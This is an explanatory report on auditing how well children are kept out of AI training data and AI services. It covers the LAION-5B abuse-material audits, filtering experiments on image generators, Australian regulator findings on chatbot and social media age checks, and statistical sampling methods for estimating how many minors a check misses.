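The best-known audits concern LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion links to captioned images that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, trained it on parts of the set. According to Fortune (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began looking for abuse images in LAION-5B in September 2023, after another researcher noticed suspicious words in the image descriptions and tipped him off.

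Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched a LAION dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) using perceptual and cryptographic hash matching, searches for images similar to known ones, and machine-learning classifiers. The researchers didn't view the images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). They found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside parties validated 1,008 (404 Media, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*). LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023.

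The figure of 3,226 can't be extrapolated to the whole dataset, because the search wasn't random. Part of it covered only images similar to ones that had already matched a list of known material. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reported that in one part of the dataset, this similarity search expanded 27 matches to 2,773 results. Searching where abuse images are likely to be is the right way to find and remove them, but they are presumably much rarer in the rest of the dataset.

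In 2024, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* reported 190 ordinary photos of Australian children in LAION-5B, after reviewing fewer than 0.0001% of the dataset's images and captions. One showed two boys aged 3 and 4 holding paintbrushes, and its caption gave their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. Others came from family blogs, schools and photographers hired by families. One was a still from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of search results.

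A search like this can't be used to calculate the total number of photos. Human Rights Watch found the 190 photos among fewer than 5,850 images, so Australian children appeared in at least 3.2% of the images it reviewed. If the sample had been random, the whole dataset would contain about 190 million photos of Australian children, or more than 30 for each child in the country. That is implausible, so the researchers must have been looking for Australian children specifically. Human Rights Watch is probably still right that 190 is a significant undercount.

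### What the cleaned release changed

LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It collected 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre, and others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links that matched, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study (LAION, 2024). It also removed about 65 million links whose images scored as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious words. A stricter "research-safe" version leaves out about 176 million links, or 3% of the original, to remove most pornography. About 5.5 billion pairs remain.

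LAION called 2,236 an upper bound and argued that it refuted estimates of many thousands, but it is an upper bound only on the images that LAION's partners already knew about and that exact matching could find. Thiel had supplied 3,114 hashes, and LAION reported only 1,714 matches. LAION didn't explain the gap, but if Thiel took all the hashes from images he had found through the dataset, exact matching missed at least 45% of them. LAION acknowledged that its original filters had not been reliable enough and recommended that anyone who builds a dataset from the web get hash lists from expert organisations.

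The cleaned release also dropped the children's photos that Human Rights Watch had reported. Human Rights Watch later counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in those photos. LAION counted 399 reported links and removed them all, though it confirmed private information in only some. There may be more children than links partly because one photo can show several children.

LAION's datasets contain "only links to content on the public web, with no images", so deleting a link leaves the photo on the blog or school website that hosts it. When Human Rights Watch raised this, LAION urged it to ask families to take the pictures down. Anyone who downloaded the old dataset still has its links, and perhaps the images. They can compare their copy with LAION's cleaned release and delete whatever LAION removed, but LAION can't make them do so.

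Models trained on the old dataset keep what they learned from the pictures, and the unlearning methods described earlier don't reliably remove it. LAION's denial that such models could reproduce personal data word for word is too broad for images, because Hong and colleagues cite research in which image generators, including Stable Diffusion, produced near-copies of their training pictures. Most children in the data are unlikely to have their photo reproduced this way, but nobody can rule it out for a particular child.

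Apart from the reported links, LAION did nothing to remove ordinary photos of children. An audit of the cleaned release suggests that many remain. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) tried about a million links, roughly 0.02% of the dataset, and retrieved 464,161 images containing 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. The dataset has no age labels, so they estimated ages with software. Most faces appeared to be between 20 and 39. But their analysis of age and ethnicity included infants, and it covered only groups that made up at least 1% of the faces, which implies roughly 800 infant faces or more. These estimates are uncertain because the software put only 60% of faces in the right age group when its developers tested it.

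### What random samples and text audits add

Hong and colleagues audited a random sample of CommonPool and estimated, from the faces the blurring tool missed, that 100 to 119 million images in the full dataset contain unblurred faces. Scaled up the same way, the 48 images of young children would correspond to about six million. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 48 images, and it excludes children whose faces the tool found. The blurring is also optional, so anyone downloading the dataset can turn it off and see those faces too.

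Audits like this become harder as the web changes. When Hong and colleagues tried to download their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, although all had worked two years earlier. In about a fifth of those failures, the website refused access. A company that downloaded the images in 2023 may still be training on pictures that an auditor can no longer see.

Some private images of children show no face. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports thousands of private details, including names and locations, in pregnancy ultrasounds from LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION dataset. A face filter wouldn't flag these scans, and a caption search would find only those whose captions mention a baby.

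Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of children in text collections. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reviews audits of widely used collections such as C4, The Pile, Dolma and RefinedWeb. These audits counted websites, personal information, overlap with test questions, and signs that site owners objected to AI training. The review doesn't describe any of them as estimating the writers' ages. The low rate of surviving email addresses in the Slovak audit is good for privacy, but a collection with no email addresses could still contain many forum posts by teenagers.

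### Training image models without children

Developers also filter out images of children to stop image generators from producing child sexual abuse material. Creţu and colleagues ran the main experiment on whether this works. They built two datasets, one with 2.3 million general web images and one with 34.3 million images containing faces. They trained image generators from scratch on each, once with all the images and once after removing those their filter flagged as showing a child.

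The filter, the combined method that had caught 93.9% of child images in the first benchmark, caught 87.3% of those among the face images. It left an estimated 518,776 child images in the larger dataset and at least 9,800 in the smaller one. It removed 26.7% of the larger dataset, although only 11.9% of the images showed children. More than half of the images it removed, about 5.6 million, had no child in them. Creţu and colleagues had rejected a slightly better filter because it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to label every image.

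Testing for abuse images would have been illegal, so researchers used "a child wearing glasses" as a harmless substitute, and people judged whether the models' pictures showed one. Filtering the training data made such pictures harder to produce, but at most 12 attempts gave a 95% chance of getting one. The children in the filtered models' pictures looked about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight in the unfiltered models' pictures, so the filter was more effective against images of young children than of teenagers.

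Most of this protection disappeared once Creţu and colleagues trained the filtered models a little further on pictures of children. The number of attempts needed fell to the unfiltered model's level for the larger dataset, and to one attempt above that level for the smaller one. Anyone can do this further training on an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published.

They also tested whether a perfect filter would stop a model from generating the excluded content. They used a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so the training data couldn't have included any pictures of it. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they trained the model further on pictures of the character, it generated the character wearing glasses, as requested, in 87 of 100 attempts. They concluded that filtering gives limited protection for models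 that people can only use through a company's service and none for open-weight models.

Producing the material that the filter is meant to prevent may be harder than these results suggest, because glasses are a much simpler addition. But commercial models train on far more data, so the same filter would leave more images of children in it, and Creţu and colleagues expect this to make the task easier. They also tested filtering alone, whereas a company's service can refuse requests, check the pictures before showing them and close accounts.

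The filtered models also lost some useful abilities. Creţu and colleagues prompted them for a "playground", a "woman" and a "mother", none of which requires a child in the picture. The model trained on the filtered face images was worse at generating playgrounds, probably because the filter had removed most pictures of them. It also produced more paintings and fewer realistic photos when prompted for a woman or a mother. Both filtered models generated older-looking mothers. A more precise filter fixed some of these problems but caused new ones on the smaller dataset. A company that filters this way also gives up generating legitimate pictures of children, such as illustrations for a picture book.

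### Keeping children apart from adult sexual content

A weaker policy is to keep images of children and adult sexual content out of the same training data. Removing known abuse images isn't enough, because an image generator can combine things that appear only separately in its training data. A model trained on both images of children and pornography might produce abuse images without having trained on any. The child-safety group Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommended in 2024 that developers remove children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the recommendations, according to Creţu and colleagues.

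A developer can do this by removing either group of images. Removing the sexual images loses less useful data, because they are a smaller share of the dataset and most companies don't want their models to produce such content anyway. But these filters also miss some images. If 3% of the billion images in the invented dataset were sexual, about the share removed from LAION's stricter release, a filter that caught 95% of them would leave 1.5 million. Stable Diffusion's developers trained version 2 without the images that scored highest for sexual content, but researchers later showed that it could still generate explicit pictures.

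Images of children and pornography have to be kept apart across all the data a model learns from. If a company trains a model on family photos with no pornography and then fine-tunes it on pornography with no children, each dataset follows the policy, but the model has been trained on both. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also fine-tune it on pornography, whatever its developer pledged.

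The policy also isn't meant to protect children's privacy. A company that trains on a hundred million family photos and no sexual content fully complies with it. Those photos could include the one of the two boys in Perth, whose caption gives their names and preschool.

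## Auditing a deployed exclusion from outside

Anyone can download a random sample of a public dataset such as CommonPool and count the children in it. A deployed age check is much harder to inspect because only the company can see its accounts, age predictions and thresholds. Outsiders rely on four kinds of evidence: companies' answers to a regulator that can legally demand them, test accounts, surveys of children and parents, and companies' counts of the accounts they have removed. Australia has produced all four since late 2025, mostly about social media but also about chatbots.

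### Questions a company has to answer

The notices that eSafety sent to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI in October 2025 covered age checks as well as training data. eSafety found that none of the four had robust age assurance between July and September 2025. They relied on app-store age ratings, ages that users declared at sign-up, or both. The ratings kept out few children because Apple's App Store then enforced them only where a parent had turned on parental controls.

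Admissions like these are strong evidence, since a company has little to gain by making its checks sound weaker than they are. Notices also reveal facts that no outsider could observe. Chai took no action when it found users below its minimum age. Neither Nomi, which had seven employees, nor Chub AI had any dedicated safety staff, while Character.AI had 37.

Reassuring answers are weaker evidence. Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi reported that they permanently banned or suspended users they found to be under age, but a company without a working check won't find many. Complaint counts are also hard to interpret. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 1,527 user reports worldwide about child sexual exploitation and abuse, and Nomi confirmed two. Nomi may be safer, have far fewer users, or make reporting harder, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

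eSafety also surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 in 2026, which gives a rough idea of how many children the missing checks affected. It found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion at some point and 8% had used a companion, or about 200,000 children across the country. About 2% had used a companion app meant for adults. The survey is much less informative about small services. Nomi's share was 0.3%, or about six of the children surveyed, so the true number of Australian children who had used it could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 17,000.

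| Service | Children aged 10 to 17 who had ever used it | What it reported changing |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 5% | Age checks for Australian users, and no chat for under-18s, from early 2026 |
| Chai | 1% | No free access in Australia as of 8 March 2026 |
| Chub AI | 0.4% | Blocked all users in Australia |
| Nomi | 0.3% | Committed to "implementing further age assurance functionality" |

eSafety welcomed these as positive developments, but only Character.AI reported having an age check in place, and it gave no error rate. Chai put its service behind a subscription the day before Australia's codes for chatbots took effect. A subscription stops a child who can't pay, but not one whose parent's card is already linked to the phone, and it also stops adults who don't want to pay. Nomi made a promise, so an auditor would have to return later to find out whether the company had kept it.

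It's also unclear how much the notices contributed to the changes. eSafety wrote that Chub AI withdrew while the regulator was engaging with the companies, but its report dates the block to 1 October 2025, more than two weeks before eSafety sent the notices. Earlier contact or the coming codes may have prompted the block. Character.AI announced a worldwide ban on open-ended chat for under-18s that autumn, so it might have changed its Australian service anyway. Some Australians may still be able to get around Chub AI's block. Before it withdrew, the company showed Australians who searched for certain companions a message that ended "Please use a VPN".

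### Opening test accounts

A tester can open an account without anyone's permission. Testing this way works best for features that work the same way for every user. For example, a single attempt is enough to find out whether a service that rejects a 14-year-old's birth date will accept a different one the next day, and the result probably holds for most users.

eSafety tests platforms itself as well as questioning them, and many of the faults in its eSafety compliance update of March 2026 are of this kind. Some social media platforms asked anyone reporting an underage user to prove that they were the child's parent, for example with a letter from a lawyer. They didn't ask for the same proof from a supposed parent who vouched that a child was 16. Other platforms' forms invited reports only about under-13s, although the legal limit was now 16. An auditor could check every platform's form in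 an afternoon.

Age prediction is statistical, so the result for one account is very weak evidence of how well it works. Suppose a tester opens 20 accounts with adult birth dates, writes like a 13-year-old on all of them for a month, and the company flags none. The company's detection rate for accounts like these is then very likely below 14%, because a higher rate would leave less than a 5% chance of missing all 20. The test doesn't measure how many real 13-year-olds behave like the tester. Common Sense Media's test had the same limit. It showed that ChatGPT could overlook repeated claims to be 13, but not how often this happens with real children.

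The birth date a tester enters determines what the test measures. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and got advice on drinking, extreme dieting and self-harm. Because their accounts gave a child's age, the test measured how ChatGPT treated users who said they were children. It couldn't show whether ChatGPT would detect a child who had lied about their age, and a developer could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

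Adults using test accounts can't find out how often a face scan passes a 15-year-old. Recruiting teenagers to try requires their parents' consent and protection from what they see if they get in. Companies may also recognise testers, who tend to open several new accounts from one place, and treat them differently from other users.

### Counting removed accounts

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s is the largest trial so far of excluding minors from services they already use. By mid-December 2025, days after the law took effect, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to figures they gave eSafety under legal notice. By early March they had blocked more than 300,000 others, including some that children had only tried to create.

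These numbers count the accounts that platforms removed or restricted. They don't show how many children lost access, because one child can have accounts on several platforms and more than one on each. Some of the accounts were inactive, and the law required platforms to remove those too so that a child who lost one account couldn't switch to an old one. Some companies also use one login for several services, and they restricted that login on their social media service even if the child had never used that service.

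In a survey of children, also by eSafety, the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in about three months. eSafety estimates that about 2.5 million Australians are aged 10 to 17. If they are spread evenly by age, about 1.9 million are 10 to 15, so the fall amounts to around 190,000 children. Platforms therefore removed or restricted roughly 25 accounts for each child who stopped having one. The difference comes partly from children under 10, children who lost only some of their accounts, and children who opened new ones.

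A high removal count can also reflect either thorough enforcement or a failure to keep children out in the first place. A platform that let in a million children and removed half of them would report more removals than one that let in hardly any. Meta (2026) reported that by 30 June it had removed access to more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts that it assessed as belonging to under-16s, over 500,000 of them before the law took effect. Without knowing how many such accounts Meta missed, an outsider can't tell whether it removed nearly all of them or fewer than half.

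The counts also don't show how many of the removed accounts belonged to people aged 16 or over. eSafety received some complaints about such removals and concluded that the problem didn't seem widespread. Those complaints are weak evidence of its extent, because someone who wrongly lost an account would probably complain to the platform first.

### Asking children, and asking their parents

eSafety published a second pair of figures that look much better for the law. In eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026), 49.7% of parents reported that their child had had an account before the ban, and 31.3% reported that the child had one afterwards. That is a fall of 18 points, compared with 10 in the survey of children. The two surveys differ in almost every part of their design.

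| | Survey of children | Survey of parents |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 803 children aged 10 to 15 | 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 |
| When | November to December 2025, and again in March to April 2026 | Once, in January to February 2026 |
| Source of the "before" figure | The same children's answers before the ban | Parents' memories after the ban |
| What counted as having an account | An account on a platform the child had used in the past four weeks | Any account in the child's own name |
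| Before | 52.4% | 49.7% |
| After | 42.1% | 31.3% |

The survey of children is part of a two-year study of 4,121 children and their parents, but the fall is based on only some of them. After three months, eSafety went back to only 1,021 of the families, to avoid tiring out the rest, and then left out children who had turned 16.

Surveying the same children twice makes the result more precise. About 37% had an account both times, 5% gained one, and roughly 15% lost theirs or were no longer clearly account holders. Based on these shares, the 10.3-point fall has a margin of error of about three points either way, ignoring any weighting of the answers. With two separate samples of 803 children, the margin would have been about five points.

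The parents answered once, so their "before" figure depends on memory. They may also have been embarrassed to admit that a child still had an account, as eSafety acknowledged. Some parents didn't know, and the survey of children is good evidence of this because it also questioned a parent of each child. Among parents whose child had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share who didn't know rose from 23.3% before the ban to 33.3% after it.

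A survey of parents could make a ban look more successful than it is if parents know about a smaller share of their children's accounts after the ban. Suppose the share of children with accounts falls from 50% to 40%, a drop of a fifth. If parents know about 77% of those accounts before the ban and 67% after, they will report a fall from about 38% to 27%, or nearly a third. Children who hide their accounts because of the ban would be counted as no longer having one. The survey of children is therefore the better guide to the law's effect, though children can also lie, and it misses those who keep an account but haven't used it for a month.

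Neither survey had a comparison group. Children normally open more accounts as they get older, so the share would probably have risen a little over those months without the ban, and the true effect may be slightly larger than 10 points. The baseline interviews also continued into December, when at least Meta was already removing accounts. NORC, an American research organisation, is running a separate study that recruited parents by text message to reach families who don't sign up for survey panels. It is following the same families over time and expects this to let it separate the ban's effects from ordinary changes as children grow up. That will be difficult without similar children who weren't subject to the ban, because all of its participants are getting older while the ban is in force.

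The results also depend on the question asked. The share of children who had used a restricted platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* that a study in the British Medical Journal found that 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds were still using social media three months into the ban. The law covers accounts, so a 13-year-old who watches YouTube without signing in doesn't count against a platform. But an auditor of a chatbot would have to count him, because the chatbot can still produce the material the age check is meant to keep from him when he is signed out.

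### Accounts that no platform had checked

Half of the children who still had an account told eSafety that the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Two thirds of parents whose child had kept an account said the same. The parents answered about two months earlier, when platforms had had less time to check ages, and some may not have known about a check their child had taken.

The most likely reason is that platforms began with the easiest accounts to find, those whose holders had declared an age under 16. An account with an older declared age stays up until something else casts doubt on it. Most platforms didn't run a further check at or near sign-up, and eSafety found that some had chosen not to use age inference for this purpose, even where they already had a model for it. Other platforms' models took months to flag an account with much confidence. A child who had overstated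 her age by a few years could therefore keep her account through the spring without doing anything. A few cases are harder to excuse, such as one in which a parent reported that her daughter's accounts stayed active although the girl had given her real date of birth.

Among children with an account, 48.7% on YouTube and 28.2% on Facebook gave the lack of any check as a reason for still having it. Platforms were removing accounts more often than before. About 35% of children who had held an account said that a platform had shut one down because of the ban. In 2024, according to eSafety's *Children and social media*, 13% of children with accounts had lost one for being under 13. But only about a quarter of the account holders in the later survey had clearly ended up without any account.

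Of the children who still had an account, 18% said a check had got their age wrong, an error that a better face-scanning algorithm might fix. Half had faced no check, so even a perfect algorithm would not have removed their accounts.

### From findings to penalties

The survey can't establish that any platform broke the law. To win a penalty in court, eSafety has to prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps. eSafety says this depends on which steps were available to each platform, how effective and costly they were, and which ones the platform took. To prove that failure, evidence that a platform never checked a large group of accounts is more useful than the 42.1%, which measures the result.

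In March eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some of these cases by the middle of the year. On 31 July it was still investigating and promised a second compliance update "in the coming weeks". In a submission to a Senate inquiry, it attributed part of the delay to its view that it was unlikely to win in court, because it couldn't compel platforms or their age-check vendors to hand over documents that might prove a breach (MLex, 2026). Even the regulator, then, couldn't obtain the error logs that would settle an audit.

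The Australian government had already proposed new powers for eSafety. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* that they would cover board minutes and internal emails. By October the powers were in force, and eSafety could also question current and former employees, according to 凤凰网's *澳大利亚准备起诉脸书、TikTok等五大平台，指控其违反未成年人社交媒体禁令* (2026). The maximum fine had doubled to A$109.2 million.

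On 19 October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that eSafety was using the new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over all five services. It had not yet filed the case, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Social media ban*, so no platform had paid a penalty under the ban after more than ten months. The platforms say they comply. Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids* reported that eSafety had meanwhile gone to court to seek penalties against Telegram under the separate codes on unlawful material.

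### Fines for AI services

Regulators elsewhere have fined AI services over age checks, mostly in cases where the service had no real check. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, the operator of a "nudification" site that used AI to make nude images of people, £50,000 for not having age checks, a failure anyone could have confirmed by visiting the site.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of the companion chatbot Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, because the service had no age check even though it claimed to exclude minors. When the authority fined the company €5 million in 2025, it considered the age check added since then still deficient. The same authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly because ChatGPT had launched without a way to verify users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

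The FTC has so far relied more on questioning companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven of them, including Character.AI's owner, OpenAI, Meta and Snap, to explain how they limit harm to children from companion chatbots and how they enforce their age limits. It issued the orders under a power to study an industry, so the answers don't by themselves lead to penalties. If the FTC publishes the answers, they will have the same strengths and weaknesses as the four companies' answers to eSafety.

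None of these fines depended on an estimate of how many children had got past a check. Regulators can manage without such estimates while some services have no check, but once most services have one that works fairly well, regulators will have to distinguish a company that misses 3% of minors from one that misses 30%.

### Estimating missed minors by random sampling

An auditor can estimate how many minors a company treats as adults by drawing accounts at random from those it treats as adult and finding out their users' real ages. The invented service from the start of this report has 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults. Its check flags 90,000 of the minors and 45,000 of the adults, which leaves 865,000 accounts in the adult version. Of these, 10,000 belong to minors, but the auditor doesn't know that number.

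If the auditor samples 10,000 of these accounts and establishes each user's age, about 116 will be minors. Scaling up gives an estimate of about 10,000 missed minors, with sampling error alone giving a range of roughly 8,200 to 11,800. To work out the share of minors that the check misses, the auditor also needs to know how many it caught. A second sample, drawn from the 135,000 flagged accounts, would show that about two thirds, or 90,000, belong to minors. The check therefore misses about 10,000 of 100,000 minors, or about 10%.

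Establishing every user's age is the hard part. The auditor might pay people to complete a document check, but a 15-year-old who has claimed to be 20 will usually ignore the invitation. Suppose that 7,000 of the 10,000 complete the check and 20 of them are minors, while the 3,000 who don't reply include another 96 minors. From the completed checks, the auditor would estimate that 0.3% of accounts belong to minors, or about 2,500 in all, which is a quarter of the true number.

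Survey statisticians deal with this by sampling again from the people who didn't answer. The auditor picks 600 of the 3,000 at random and tries much harder to get them to take part, offering more money, other ways of proving age and a phone call. If everyone in this smaller group takes part, about 19 will be minors. Each represents five of the 3,000, so they add 95 to the original 20, and the estimate rises to about 9,900 missed minors.

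| Method, with 10,000 accounts sampled | Estimated missed minors | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Every user's age known | 10,000 | 8,200 to 11,800 |
| Only the 7,000 who reply | 2,500 | 1,400 to 3,600 |
| The 7,000, plus 600 of the others | 9,900 | 6,200 to 13,700 |

The second row has the narrowest range but is badly wrong, because the range doesn't account for who failed to reply. The last row is less precise but includes the true figure. In practice, some of the 600 would still refuse, and the auditor should then report one result that counts all the refusers as adults and another that counts them all as minors. If 60 refuse, the second result will be much higher than the first, because those 60 represent 300 people in the sample and about 26,000 accounts on the service. An audit with many refusals may establish little more than a minimum for the true figure.

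Minors are more likely to take part in an audit if they won't lose their accounts for it. When a child under 16 reports bullying, eSafety doesn't tell the platform that the account belongs to a child, in case the fear of losing the account stops children from asking for help. An auditor could likewise give the company only totals. The auditor would then know about individual children in the adult version and leave them there. An ethics committee might accept that for a social network but perhaps not for a chatbot that offers sexual role-play.

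Sampling some groups more heavily gives a more precise estimate for the same money. Suppose that 10% of the adult accounts look doubtful, because their prediction scores fall just short of the threshold or their users passed a face scan on the second or third try, and that these accounts include 80% of the missed minors. An auditor who checks 5,000 doubtful accounts and 5,000 others, then weights the results back to their true proportions, cuts the margin of error from about 1,800 minors to 1,300. A simple random sample would have to be about twice as large to match this. The auditor still needs the 5,000 other accounts, because the minors whom the company's system rates most likely to be adults are in that group.

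An auditor needs a large sample to confirm that very few minors have been missed. If the auditor checks *n* randomly chosen accounts and finds no minors, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that minors make up less than 0.1% of adult accounts would therefore require checking about 3,000 accounts and finding no minors. Among 900 million adult accounts, 0.1% would still be 900,000 minors.

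Alternatively, the auditor can start from the children, as eSafety did, by choosing families at random and asking to see which version of the service each child gets. This doesn't require the company's account list, and it finds children who use a parent's account, whom a check of the account holder's passport would miss. It works well for a service like ChatGPT that a large share of children use. But only 0.3% of children use Nomi, so an auditor would have to contact more than 30,000 children to find 100 users. A service that small can realistically be audited only from its own accounts.

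Sampling accounts requires the company's help or a legal order. The auditor should choose the date and have the company freeze its list of accounts that day, since a company with a month's warning could run a stricter age check first. The list should include signed-out users if the service admits them. The auditor also has to record the version and threshold of the check, because a figure for one setup doesn't apply to another. The auditor should decide what counts as a minor before starting. Meta's auditors accepted stated ages when they assessed its advertising under European law, and an auditor who did the same here would find no missed minors.

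The auditor can use the same sample to audit training data. Once the auditor has found the 116 minors, the company can check whether it copied their conversations into a training set, provided it kept records linking the two. If it copied them, the auditor can also estimate how much of the training text minors wrote, which no outsider can work out from the model itself.
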